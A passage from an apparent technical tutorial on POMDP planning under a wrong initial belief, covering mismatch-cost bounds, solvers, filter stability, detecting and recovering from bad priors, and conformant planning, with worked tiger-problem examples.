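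Suppose the designer thinks the true probability of "tiger left" is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.99. For a single run, the agent can plan with the average, 0.745, because each plan's expected return is linear in the initial belief. The second plan in the table is then best, with an expected return of 5.56. A designer who can't say how plausible each value is can't compute this average, and needs a method such as AB-HSVI, which plans for a set of initial beliefs and is described in a later section.

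### A bound on the mismatch cost

Alpha-vectors also give a limit on the mismatch cost in any problem with finitely many states. Let d be the true initial distribution and b the agent's initial belief. Let α_d and α_b be the alpha-vectors of the plans that are best for each. Since α_b is best for b, we know that b·(α_d − α_b) ≤ 0. Subtracting this quantity from the mismatch cost can only increase it:

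mismatch cost = d·(α_d − α_b) ≤ (d − b)·(α_d − α_b)

≤ (L1 distance from d to b) × (largest difference between α_d and α_b in any state)

For the agent that starts at 0.99 when the true probability is 0.5, the first line gives an upper bound of 0.49 × 4.84 + 0.49 × 105.16 = 53.9, and the actual mismatch cost is 50.16. The difference, 3.74, is how much better its plan was than listening under the agent's initial belief. The second line gives a much looser bound of 0.98 × 105.16 ≈ 103.

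If an agent's plan has an expected return from b within ε of the best, the same argument works with ε added to the bound.

Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, prove a similar result for a much wider class of problems, including those with continuous states. They work with costs instead of rewards. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and c_max, and the discount factor is γ, then:

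mismatch cost ≤ 2 × (L1 distance) × c_max / (1 − γ)

The proof sums two errors: the change in a fixed plan's cost when the initial distribution changes, and the change in the lowest achievable cost. Each is at most the L1 distance between the two initial distributions times c_max / (1 − γ). The theorem makes no assumption about how informative the sensors are or how the state changes.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose that costs run from 0 to 1, the discount factor is 0.95 and the L1 distance is 0.1. The total discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and the theorem limits the mismatch cost to 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4, a fifth of that maximum. To guarantee a mismatch cost of at most 1% of the maximum, the designer would need a distance of at most 0.005. With five equally likely starting states, raw frequencies from about 250 logged starts typically come within 0.1 of the true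 distribution, but getting within 0.005 would take about 100,000 starts.

For finitely many states, the alpha-vector argument gives a limit half as large as Kara and Yüksel's, because any two total costs differ by at most c_max / (1 − γ). In the example, the limit is 2 instead of 4, and some problems reach it. Suppose a hidden switch is permanently up or down, and the agent guesses its position at every step without learning whether it was right. Each wrong guess costs 1. If the switch is up 55% of the time but the agent's initial belief is 50%, both guesses look equally good to the agent, so it may always guess "down". That has an expected cost of 11, which is 2 more than the expected cost of always guessing "up".

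Most agents do better than this bound, which ignores that later observations often correct the belief, as the next section explains, and that many errors in b0 leave the plan unchanged. The bound also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, which can be misleading. Kara and Yüksel point out that the prior sometimes has no effect on the long-run average cost. This happens when the agent's beliefs settle into a single long-run pattern and the initial belief is among those the pattern covers.

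### Priors that look close but give different costs

When states are continuous, two priors can look almost identical and still be far apart in L1 distance. In one of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the state is either 1/2 or 1, with equal probability. The sensor reports only whether the state is at least 1/2, and the agent then guesses the state, aiming to minimize the squared error. Both states produce the same reading, so the best guess is always 3/4, with a squared error of 1/16.

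Suppose the designer's prior puts the lower state slightly too low, at 1/2 − 1/n. Under this prior, the sensor distinguishes the two states perfectly, so the planner predicts a cost of 0. It plans to guess 1 whenever the sensor reports "at least 1/2". In the real problem the sensor always gives that reading, so half of the time the guess is off by 1/2, and the expected cost is 1/8. This is twice the lowest possible cost, however large n is.

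As n grows, these priors converge weakly to the true one, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under the true prior. The L1 distance stays at 1 because half of the probability is always on the wrong point. Kara and Yüksel's theorem therefore still holds, but it does not guarantee a small mismatch cost.

A designer can learn a prior from samples by logging n independent starting states and giving each a probability of 1/n. As n grows, this prior converges weakly to the true distribution with probability 1. If the true distribution is continuous, however, the L1 distance between the two stays at 2, the maximum, because the logged points have zero probability under the true distribution.

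The problem also arises with another sensor from Kara and Yüksel's paper, which reports the exact state half of the time and a random number between 0 and 1 otherwise. If the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent is again judged by squared error, the best guess is halfway between the reading and 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.0625. If the agent's prior is instead made of logged states, a new reading almost never matches one exactly, so the agent treats it as a sensor failure and guesses the log's average, about 0.5. Its expected squared error is about 0.083, a third above the best, and a longer log does not help. The planner predicts only about 0.042, because under its own prior half of the readings identify the state exactly.

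Kara and Yüksel use this sensor with priors that divide the interval into ever finer stripes and assign zero probability to every second stripe. The probability of any fixed set of states converges to its true value, a stronger condition than weak convergence. Even so, the mismatch cost converges to 5/432, about 19% of the lowest possible cost.

The problem disappears if a small change in the state makes only a small L1 change in the distribution of sensor readings, as it does for a sensor with Gaussian noise. Kara and Yüksel also assume that costs are bounded and continuous, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that small changes in the state or action have small effects on the next state. Under these assumptions, the mismatch cost falls to zero with probability 1 as the number of logged starts grows.

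If the sensor isn't smooth, the designer can fit a density to the log instead of using the raw points. When the true distribution has a density, suitable estimators converge to it in L1 distance. With finitely many states, the raw points are enough, because weak convergence and L1 convergence are equivalent.

### Solvers that search from one starting belief

An exact solver finds the best plan for every possible initial belief, so the designer can change b0 afterwards without solving the problem again. But the number of plans can grow very quickly. To extend the plans by one step, a solver that tries every combination builds a new plan for each way to choose a first action and an existing plan to follow after each observation. With three actions and two observations, as in the tiger problem, three one-step plans become 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step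 plans. Most of these are not the best for any belief, so the solver can discard them, but identifying them also takes computation.

Point-based solvers save computation by finding the best plan only at selected beliefs. The algorithms in Pineau, Gordon and Thrun's *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* generally select beliefs that the agent could reach, which they find by simulating actions and observations. They handled problems with about 1,000 states, ten times as many as researchers typically used to test such methods, and sometimes needed fewer belief points than states. Spaan explains that the method relies on plans computed at these points also working well at other beliefs, which depends on the problem and the points chosen.

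Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a point-based method, builds a search tree with b0 at its root. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012) makes its aim explicit, which is to minimise the return lost from the b0 given with the problem. HSVI works as follows:

1. Set a lower and an upper bound on the best return from every belief.
2. Starting at b0, follow the actions and observations that look most useful for narrowing the gap between the bounds, and update the bounds at the beliefs along the way.
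3. Repeat until the gap at b0 is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Return the policy that corresponds to the lower bound.

The HSVI algorithm in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) guarantees that its policy, when started from the initial belief b0, loses at most ε compared with the best one. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (2013) describes an earlier method, published by Satia and Lave in 1973, that also searches from a given initial belief. In discounted problems, it finds a policy within any chosen tolerance of the best one after a finite search. SARSOP, another point-based solver, narrows the search further by concentrating, according to Spaan, on the beliefs that an agent could reach from b0 by following an optimal policy.

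The guarantee does not carry over to a different initial belief. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) gets its initial upper bound by assuming that the agent will see the state after one action, and its initial lower bound from plans that ignore observations. Applying these bounds to the tiger problem at b0 = 0.99 gives an upper bound of 9, the return from listening once and then knowing where the tiger is. The lower bound is 8.9, the expected return from immediately opening the door that is 99% likely to be safe. With a tolerance of 0.1, the solver would stop without searching.

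The resulting policy's value is within 0.1 of the optimum at a belief of 0.99. Suppose the designer then learns that the tiger is equally likely to be on either side and changes the filter's initial belief to 0.5, but keeps the policy. The agent now starts with the correct belief, but the solver has stored only plans that open a door immediately, and each of these is worth −45 at a belief of 0.5. A designer who changes b0 should therefore recheck the plan as well as the filter.

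HSVI's bounds make this check easy because they are valid at every belief, even where they are far apart. At 0.5, the upper bound is still 9 and the lower bound is −45, a gap of 54, so the policy may be very poor there. The solver can continue from the new start with the bounds it already has.

Faster methods may use the initial belief crudely. In one that Spaan describes, the agent acts as though the most likely state were certain. If "tiger left" has a probability of 0.51, the agent opens the right door at once, for an expected return of −43.9. Another method, QMDP, uses all the probabilities but assumes that the agent will know the state after one action. In the tiger problem, a QMDP agent listens until the probability of one side exceeds 0.991. It therefore listens if it starts at 0.99, although opening the door is slightly better, but it follows the best plan if it starts at 0.5.

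### Planning during the run

Online planners choose an action for the current belief, carry it out, update the belief and plan again. They don't need a policy made in advance for a particular b0, so a designer can change the initial belief just before a run. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) discusses methods that first examine likely future beliefs whose long-term value is still uncertain. At the first step, the initial belief determines which future beliefs are likely, and so where these methods use their computing time.

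POMCP, a planner available in pomdp_py, estimates the value of actions by simulation. Each simulation starts from a state drawn at random from the current belief, which is b0 at the first step. If b0 assigns a probability of 0.99 to "tiger left", about 10 in 1,000 simulations at that step start with the tiger on the right.

An agent with a limited number of simulations can miss an unlikely but dangerous start. Suppose the tiger has a 3% chance of being on the right. Opening the right door is worth 6.7, but the best plan, which starts with listening, is worth 7.85. If the agent runs only 50 simulations, there is a 22% chance that none of them begins with the tiger on the right. In that case, opening the right door would look safe, just as it would to an agent whose b0 was a point mass on "left". Running about 150 simulations would reduce the chance of missing that start to 1%.

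If the planner draws its starting states from a particle filter, more simulations help only if at least one particle represents the dangerous state. If the filter starts with 50 particles drawn from the same belief, there is again a 22% chance that none has the tiger on the right, in which case the planner will never simulate that start, however long it runs.

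## How long a wrong initial belief lasts

A wrong initial belief lowers an agent's return only while the belief lasts. In some problems a few observations correct it, and in others it never goes away.

In the tiger problem, each report is correct 85% of the time. An agent that starts out thinking both sides equally likely listens until one side leads by three reports, when the probability that the tiger is on that side reaches 0.9945. Suppose the tiger is on the right but the agent starts out 99% sure it is on the left. Under that belief, its best plan would be to open the right-hand door at once, so suppose also that it has to keep listening.

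The agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 on the left, and each "right" report divides those odds by 5.67. Once "right" leads by three reports, the agent considers the right side more likely, with a probability of 0.65. A lead of five gives 0.983, still short of the usual confidence, and a lead of six gives 0.997. The lead grows by 0.7 per listen on average, so reaching six takes about 8.6 listens.

| Initial probability on the wrong side | Lead that makes the true side more probable | Lead that gives the usual confidence | Average listens to usual confidence |
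|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 6 | 8.6 |
| 0.999 | 4 | 7 | 10.0 |
| 0.999999 | 8 | 11 | 15.7 |
| 1 | never | never | never |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the initial odds against the truth. An agent that gives the truth one chance in a million needs less than twice as many listens as one that gives it one chance in a hundred. An agent that gives it no chance never recovers, because the tiger does not move and listening cannot raise a probability of zero.

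### The support condition

Theorems about recovery from a wrong prior usually exclude the case in the last row of the table. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (Kara and Yüksel, 2020) does this by requiring the true initial distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's prior, which means that every set of states with probability 0 under the prior also has probability 0 under the true distribution. With finitely many states, b0 must give positive probability to every state in which the environment can start, and it may also give positive probability to other states.

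If the true distribution over states is continuous, a finite set of particles always fails this test, because the particles' exact positions have zero probability under that distribution. Random movement can fix this, since an exact prediction step would turn each particle into a spread of possible next states.

Absolute continuity doesn't guarantee recovery. If the tiger stays put and the agent hears nothing, a prior of 0.99 remains 0.99 forever. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, describe two ways the wrong belief and the correct one can converge. The environment's transitions can erase the influence of the starting state, or the observations can reveal the current state.

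### Transitions that erase the start

The Dobrushin coefficient δ(T) measures how little the next state depends on the current one under a set of transitions T. The overlap between two current states is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of their two transition probabilities. δ(T) is the smallest overlap between any two current states. It is 1 if every current state leads to the same distribution over next states, and 0 if some pair of current states has no possible next state in common.

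The machine from the section on priors breaks with probability 0.05 on a day when it is working, and its owners fix it with probability 0.15 on a day when it is broken. A working machine therefore has a 0.95 chance of working the next day and a 0.05 chance of being broken. For a broken machine, the chances are 0.15 and 0.85. The overlap between these two distributions is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, so without observations, each day multiplies the L1 distance between two beliefs by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

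Observations complicate this, because a Bayesian update can push two beliefs apart. In one of McDonald and Yüksel's examples with three states, the correct belief is (0.05, 0.65, 0.3) and the wrong one is (0.2, 0.65, 0.15), an L1 distance of 0.3. After one observation, the expected distance is 0.373. Their theorem limits this expansion using the same coefficient for the sensor, δ(Q), which measures how much the distributions of readings from different states overlap. On average, one full step of the filter multiplies the distance by at most:

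(1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(Q))

The second factor comes from the two places where the prior enters Bayes' rule. A wrong prior changes the product of prior and likelihood, which contributes at most the original distance, and the normalising constant, which contributes at most 1 − δ(Q) times that distance. If the two factors multiply to less than 1, the expected error shrinks at least geometrically. This is true for any sensor when δ(T) exceeds 0.5.

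Suppose the machine's owners test it every day, and the test reports a fault in 80% of broken machines and 10% of working ones. Then δ(Q) = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A machine that breaks with probability 0.3 and gets fixed with probability 0.4 has δ(T) = 0.7, so the factor is 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, and the expected error roughly halves each day. For the slower machine, the factor is 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the expected error shrinks.

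The effect of a wrong prior still fades in the slower machine's filter, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the theorem's condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The theorem would guarantee it if the owners stopped testing, because a sensor that gives no information has δ(Q) = 1 and the factor would fall to 0.8. McDonald and Yüksel acknowledge that their condition favours uninformative sensors. With a perfect sensor, both filters identify the state after one reading, so the distance between them is exactly 0. The bound still allows that distance to double, because it adds the two errors even though they cancel.

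The tiger problem is further from meeting the condition. The tiger never moves while the agent listens, so δ(T) = 0. The reports have δ(Q) = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, which gives a factor of 1.7. Since the tiger stays put, any guarantee for the listening agent has to come from its observations.

### Observations that reveal the state

Golowich and colleagues measure how well observations separate beliefs by the largest number g such that, for any two beliefs, the L1 distance between their predicted observations is at least g times the L1 distance between the beliefs. A sensor that gives no information has g = 0. In the tiger problem, g = 0.7, because moving 0.1 of probability from left to right changes the chance of a "right" report by 0.07.

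Their theorem compares a filter that starts from a uniform prior with the correct belief, both updated on the same observations. In its informal version, the expected L1 distance between the two after t steps is at most (1 − g⁴)ᵗ × S, where S is the number of states. For the tiger, this bound is 0.76ᵗ × 2, or 0.008 after 20 listens.

The proven version is much weaker numerically. It contains an unspecified constant, and in the lemma behind it, each step multiplies a measure of the error by 1 − g⁴/2⁴⁰. At that rate, guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 would take more than 20 trillion listens. The theorem is valuable because it holds for any transitions and any policy, and the number of steps it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the accuracy required. Earlier results of this kind either assumed that the transitions mix or showed only a slower, polynomial decline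 in the error.

In the tiger problem, direct calculation shows that the expected distance after t listens is at most (2√(0.85 × 0.15))ᵗ, or 0.714ᵗ. This bound falls below 0.01 after 14 listens and is 0.0012 after 20.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a separate bound by a simpler argument that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)), where p is the correct belief and q the wrong one. A Bayesian update never increases the expected divergence, but it can increase the expected L1 distance. In McDonald and Yüksel's three-state example, on average, the divergence falls from 0.139 to 0.104 while the L1 distance rises from 0.3 to 0.373.

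Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) restate the result for non-uniform priors in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*. If the prior gives every state at least a fraction φ of the probability that the correct belief gives it, the number of steps needed is at most a fixed number, which depends on the required accuracy, plus a term proportional to log(1/φ). There is no guarantee when φ = 0. The bound matches the count at the start of the section. When the tiger is on the right, φ is 0.01 for the agent that is 99% sure of the left, and one in a million for the most confident agent that can still recover. The direct calculation guarantees a distance below 0.01 after 21 listens for the first agent and 35 for the second.

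A positive g isn't necessary for recovery either. For g to be positive, there must be at least as many possible observations as states, and many problems have far fewer. The robot in the circular corridor has 26 positions and only two possible readings, so g = 0, but it can still find its position from the sequence of readings as it moves.

For problems with finitely many states and no choice of actions, Golowich and colleagues cite a result that the filter eventually forgets a wrong prior if and only if any two initial distributions that produce the same observations also lead to the same distribution of states in the long run. This condition does not establish how quickly the filter forgets. Kara and Yüksel note in their work on finite-memory Q-learning that arguments based on informative observations often show only that the error vanishes eventually.

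### Actions that hide the error

An agent that can choose its actions may choose ones that give it no information about the state. The theorem of Golowich and colleagues rules this out by assuming that the observation depends only on the state, so it is equally informative whatever the agent does. If the tiger agent could also wait with its ears covered, g would be 0.7 for listening and 0 for waiting, and an agent that always waited would keep its initial belief forever.

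McDonald and Yüksel use the lowest δ(T) of any action, so if the condition holds for that value, it holds under every policy. This can be too strict. In the crying baby problem, feeding has a coefficient of 1 and ignoring the baby has a coefficient of 0.1. The lowest value is therefore 0.1 and the condition fails, even though a carer who feeds the baby every few hours erases the effect of her initial belief each time.

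A wrong prior can lead the agent to choose an uninformative action. An agent that is 99% sure of the tiger's position opens a door without listening. A robot arm that is 99% sure its reset worked starts without checking, so its prior may stay at 99% through a run of failed resets unless someone compares that figure with the results. Both priors have full support, and both agents have sensors that would correct the error within a few readings. The agents don't use them because, given their beliefs, they expect to gain less from a reading than they would lose by taking it.

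### Limited memory and errors in the model

Filter stability also matters for agents with limited memory. An agent that keeps only its last N observations can compute a belief as if the process had begun N steps ago from some fixed prior. That prior is usually wrong, so the agent depends on the filter forgetting it. Kara and Yüksel use McDonald and Yüksel's result to show that if the one-step factor α is below 1, the expected error in the belief is at most 2αᴺ. The return lost by discarding older observations then shrinks exponentially as N grows.

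*Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* (Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel, 2025) extends this approach to continuous states and observations. It groups the readings into finitely many bins and bounds the return lost through both the grouping and the limited memory. Coarser readings contain less information, but they can make stability easier to prove because merging two readings never reduces the overlap between states, and more overlap raises δ(Q) and lowers the factor.

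A wrong prior enters the calculation once, while a wrong model adds an error at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study the second problem for systems that learn from human preferences while some of the person's state, such as their goals, stays hidden. They give both filters the same correct prior, so that the only differences come from learned transition and observation probabilities. Their stability condition is stricter:

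(1 − δ(T)) × (4 − 3δ(Q)) < 1

Here each coefficient is the lowest over all the models under consideration. With a sensor as noisy as the daily machine test, δ(T) must exceed 0.68, compared with 0.41 when only the prior is wrong. Even then, more observations can't remove the error caused by a wrong model, though they can remove the error caused by a wrong prior in a stable problem. If each step adds an error of at most c and the factor on the left is α, the bound levels off at c/(1 − α), which is 5c when α = 0.8.

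### Detecting a wrong prior

The filter's normalising constants measure how well the agent predicted each observation, and their product is the probability of the whole record under the initial belief. Suppose the agent's first three reports are all "right". The probability of this record is 0.99 × 0.15³ + 0.01 × 0.85³ = 0.009 under a prior of 0.99 on the left. It is 0.309 under a uniform prior, about 33 times as high.

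Each report is much less surprising on its own. The agent with the 0.99 prior gives the first a probability of 0.157, the second 0.188 and the third 0.321. The probabilities rise because each report shifts the agent's belief. A monitor that checked each report separately and raised an alarm only for probabilities below 5% would not flag any of them.

An agent that is certain the tiger is on the left gives every "right" report a probability of 0.15, however many it hears. If the tiger is on the right, the geometric mean of the probabilities the agent gives to the reports it hears tends to 0.19, compared with 0.66 for an agent that has recovered from a wrong belief. Surprise that fades suggests a wrong prior that the filter is already correcting, while surprise that stays at the same level suggests a missing state or an error in the model.

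Three "right" reports don't prove that the 0.99 prior was wrong. If the prior is correct, three such reports occur in about 9 of every 1,000 runs, and the tiger is on the right in 6 of those 9. The agent may have had one of these rare starts. To test the prior, a designer needs the first reports from many runs. Over 20 runs, the designer should expect about three first reports of "right" if the 0.99 prior is correct and ten if the uniform prior is correct.

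During a run, the designer can use an automatic monitor to check the agent's prior against a broad one. After each observation, the monitor divides the probability of all observations so far under the broad prior by their probability under the agent's prior, and it raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds 100. If the agent's prior and model are correct, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most 1 in 100 by Ville's inequality, however long the run lasts.

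With a uniform distribution as the broad prior, the alarm goes off for the agent that is certain the tiger is on the left once "right" reports outnumber "left" reports by four. If the tiger is on the right, this takes 5.7 listens on average. If it is on the left, a false alarm occurs in about one run in 1,000. For the agent that starts at 0.99, the ratio can't exceed 50, because its prior gives the right side one fiftieth of the probability that the uniform prior does. The alarm therefore never goes off for this agent, but the filter corrects its belief anyway.

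Observations cannot correct some wrong beliefs. Golowich and colleagues cite a classical result by Blackwell and Dubins that, under absolute continuity, an agent's predictions of future observations eventually match the correct ones. Even then, the agent's belief about the state may still be wrong. For example, if two rooms look identical from every position, a robot in one of them can predict each reading perfectly while assigning a probability of 0.99 to being in the other.

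### Recovering from false certainty

If the agent observes something that its belief ruled out, the textbook code described earlier returns a uniform belief. Updating a broad prior with the observation is better because the agent keeps the information the observation provides.

If the initial belief was the only mistake, the agent can also replay its earlier observations from the broad prior. Suppose an agent that was certain of the left side has heard five "right" reports and one "left" report when the alarm makes it restart. A reset to 0.5 discards all six reports, and the agent needs 4.3 more listens on average to regain its usual confidence. Replaying the six reports immediately gives the right side a probability of 0.999.

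Replaying old readings is the wrong remedy if the state changed in a way the model does not include, because those readings describe the earlier state. Roboticists call this the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone moves a robot that has already found its position and the filter receives no information about the move. Recovering from this is harder than finding a position from scratch, because the filter starts with high confidence in the wrong position.

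A similar test for the tiger agent is to move the tiger to the right after the agent has heard 20 more "left" reports than "right" ones. An exact filter then needs 23 more "right" reports than "left" ones, or about 33 listens on average, to reach the confidence it usually requires. A particle filter never recovers, because by then all its particles are on the left and none can move.

The standard remedy is to inject random particles, replacing a small share of the set at each step with states drawn from a broad distribution. This has the same effect as adding to the model a small chance that the state jumps at random. If 1% of the probability is spread evenly over both sides at each step, the tiger agent's belief can never exceed 0.9989. After the tiger moves, six "right" reports in a row restore the usual confidence, compared with 23 for the exact filter without injection. The drawback is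 that injecting more particles lowers the cap on confidence. With a 5% share, the cap would be 0.9945, and the agent would barely reach the level at which it normally opens a door.

Injection also gives the transitions a positive Dobrushin coefficient, equal to the share injected. Meeting McDonald and Yüksel's condition in the tiger problem would require a share above 41%, though the agent can recover with far less.

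Replacing a fixed share of particles wastes them while the filter is working well. In *Probabilistic Robotics*, Thrun, Burgard and Fox vary the share using a fast and a slow running average of the particles' weights before normalisation. The share is 1 minus the ratio of the fast average to the slow one, or 0 if that is negative. For a confident and correct tiger agent, the average weight is about 0.745. After the tiger moves, it falls to about 0.255. If the fast average has fully adjusted and the slow one has not yet changed, the filter replaces 66% of its particles. A blocked or faulty sensor also lowers the weights, so the method can scatter particles even when the robot's belief is correct.

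Experiments with robots support both random injection and more selective methods. Thrun, Fox and colleagues compared three particle filters on data from a crowded museum, measuring the share of the time each had lost the robot's position. Adding random particles to the plain filter reduced this time, and drawing particles to fit the latest reading reduced it further. The 2025 tests of sparse pose sampling began with no belief about the robot's position, so they measured how well each method found the robot but not how quickly it would detect that the robot had been moved.

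### Learning about the start afterwards

The agent can also use later observations to learn about its starting state, which may differ from its present state. A robot that has to return to an unknown starting point needs this information, as does a designer who wants to improve b0 for future runs.

*ISC-POMDPs* computes the current belief about the starting state from a joint belief over pairs of states, one for the start and one for the present. Initially, each pair of identical states has the probability that b0 gives that state, and all other pairs have probability zero. The filter then updates the pairs as usual, except that transitions change only the present state. Adding up the probabilities of all pairs that share a starting state gives the current belief about that state. With N states there are N² pairs, which is 676 for the 26-position corridor but about 130 billion for the 360,000-cell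 floor.

To update its belief about the starting state, an agent needs a joint belief over the starting and current states, because what a new observation implies about the start depends on how each possible start connects to the present. Suppose two carers both give a probability of 0.825 that the baby was hungry at the start, and one of them has just fed it. If the baby now cries, the other carer learns something about the start, but the carer who fed it does not, because feeding leaves a baby sated whether or not it was hungry before.

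In the earlier example, the carer starts from a uniform prior, ignores the baby once and hears it cry. A baby that started hungry would cry with probability 0.8, and one that started sated with probability 0.17, so the probability that the baby started hungry is 0.825. The probability that it is hungry now is higher, at 0.907, because it may have become hungry since then.

If the carer keeps ignoring the baby and it keeps crying, the two beliefs move further apart. The probability that the baby is currently hungry approaches 1. The probability that it started hungry rises to 0.890 after the second cry and then levels off at 0.899, because a baby that started sated would probably also be hungry and crying by now. However long the crying continues, it can multiply the odds of a hungry start by at most 8.9. The carer's initial belief therefore still affects her estimate of how the baby started,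 even after it has stopped affecting her estimate of whether the baby is hungry now.

The transitions that remove a wrong prior's effect on the agent's belief also remove the evidence about where the run began. If the state never changes, as in the tiger problem, the starting state is also the current state, and further listening can identify it.

A designer can improve b0 by using the logs of many runs to compute the final belief about each run's starting state, then averaging these beliefs. Each belief still depends on the old b0, so the designer uses the average as a new prior, recomputes the beliefs from the same logs, and repeats until the average stops changing. If the first prior gives a starting state probability 0, that state's probability stays at 0 in every round.

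## Planning for a set of possible starts instead of one prior

The methods so far give the agent a single initial belief, even when the designer has little reason to prefer it to others. The designer can instead list the possible starting states, or several candidate priors, and look for a plan that works acceptably for all of them. The simplest plans of this kind use no probabilities.

### Sequences that work from every start

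Conformant planning is the search for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible start without using observations. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2011) traces it to Michie's blind robot problem of 1974, in which a robot without sensors could be anywhere in a room and must still complete its task.

Suppose the room is a 3 × 3 grid of squares, and a robot that drives into a wall stays where it is. The robot can reach the centre from any square by moving west twice, south twice, east once and north once. The first move west leaves six possible squares, and the second leaves the three along the west wall. The moves south reduce these to two and then to one, the south-west corner. The moves east and north then take the robot to the centre.

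Conformant plans can also handle actions with uncertain results. In Cimatti and Roveri's version of a standard puzzle, one of two packages contains a live bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet defuses the bomb. Dunking either package may clog the toilet, and the agent must flush a clogged toilet before dunking anything else. The goal is a defused bomb and a clear toilet.

| Action | What could be true afterwards | Possible states |
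|---|---|---|
| (start) | Live bomb in either package, toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | Live bomb in either package, toilet clear | 2 |
| Dunk package 1 | Bomb defused, or live in package 2; toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | Bomb defused, or live in package 2; toilet clear | 2 |
| Dunk package 2 | Bomb defused, toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | Bomb defused, toilet clear | 2 |

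Two states remain at the end because the agent never finds out which package held the bomb. It flushes first because the toilet might be clogged, and Cimatti and Roveri require each action to be possible in every state the agent could be in. They want to exclude plans such as starting to repair an electrical device without being sure the power is off.

Their algorithm works backwards from the goal. For each action, it collects the states in which the action is possible and certain to reach the goal. It then repeats this with each of these sets as the new target, adding one action at a time to the front of the plan, until one set includes every possible start. This gives the shortest conformant plan. If the algorithm runs out of new sets first, no conformant plan exists.

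Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, turn a problem with deterministic actions into an ordinary planning problem with a known start. The facts in the new problem are conditional, such as "if the robot started in the north-east corner, it is now by the west wall". If a fact holds in every case, the planner can drop the condition.

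Keeping a separate case for every start would take a lot of computation, but Palacios and Geffner show that a few critical starts are often enough. In the empty room, only two opposite corners are needed. If robots started in these two corners and a third started on any other square, and all three followed the same commands, the third would always stay within the rectangle between the other two. A plan that brings both corner robots to the centre therefore works from every square, so even a room of 10,000 squares needs only two cases. A planner based on this method performed best in the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition.

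### Plans that branch on observations

Some problems have no conformant plan. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) gives the example of a security robot that must make sure a window is locked. The window is shut, but the robot doesn't know whether it is locked. Flipping the lock would unlock a locked window, so no sequence of actions works from both starts unless the robot can check the window first. If it can, it flips the lock only when the window is unlocked.

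This result depends on the rule against attempting actions that might be impossible. If pushing a locked window and flipping the lock of an open one had no effect, the robot could lock the window from either start by pushing it up, flipping the lock, pushing it down and flipping the lock again.

*Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) describes contingent planning as conformant planning with a sensor model added. A contingent plan is a tree that branches on what the agent observes. If actions and observations are deterministic, each start leads down one path through the tree. Twenty yes-or-no unknowns give 1,048,576 possible starts, so the tree can be enormous. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) therefore proposes planning during the run instead of preparing for every possible observation.

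These methods represent a belief by its support alone, so an observation helps only if it rules out a state. In the tiger problem, a report that is right 85% of the time never rules out either side, so no plan can guarantee the treasure, however long the agent listens. The support is still useful for blocking dangerous actions, which is how the shields in the next section work.

### When the start is the only uncertainty

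In a deterministic POMDP, only the starting state is uncertain. Examples in *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited*, by Blai Bonet, include the game Mastermind, where the secret code is the hidden starting state, and fault diagnosis with reliable tests. In *Contributions on complexity bounds for Deterministic Partially Observed Markov Decision Process* (2023), the agent also receives an observation of the starting state before its first action.

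The agent can track its belief by recording the state each possible start would have led to by now and crossing off any start that conflicts with an observation. The remaining starts keep their relative prior probabilities. With n states, the entry for each start is either one of those states or "crossed off", so the agent can reach at most (n + 1)ⁿ beliefs from a given b0, while a general POMDP typically has infinitely many.

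Bonet considers both the expected cost of a plan, which requires a prior, and its worst-case cost, which requires only a set of starts. The two can favour different plans. Suppose a machine has one of four faults, A to D, and a plan's cost is the number of yes-or-no tests it uses. Splitting the faults into pairs always identifies the fault in two tests. Testing for A, then B, then C can take three, but it averages only 1.5 if A has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each.

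A deterministic problem can still need a very long plan. In an example adapted from an idea of Bonet's, an agent starts at the first position of one of four rings, which have 2, 3, 5 and 7 positions, but doesn't know which ring it is on. Each step moves it one position around its ring. Its final action succeeds only at the last position of a ring and ruins the task anywhere else. The agent has to take 209 steps to be certain it is at a last position, because 210 is the smallest number that 2, 3, 5 and 7 all divide.

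*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) shows that, for any finite number of turns, every POMDP is equivalent to a deterministic one with all of its uncertainty in the starting state. It is as if every random outcome were drawn in advance and hidden in that state. For 20 listens in the tiger problem, this would give about 2.1 million possible starting states.

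A conformant or contingent plan for this deterministic version would have to succeed even if all 20 reports were wrong, which has a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁷. Designers who know a sensor's error rate will usually want to keep using that rate and plan for the worst case only where they lack probabilities.

### The worst prior in a set

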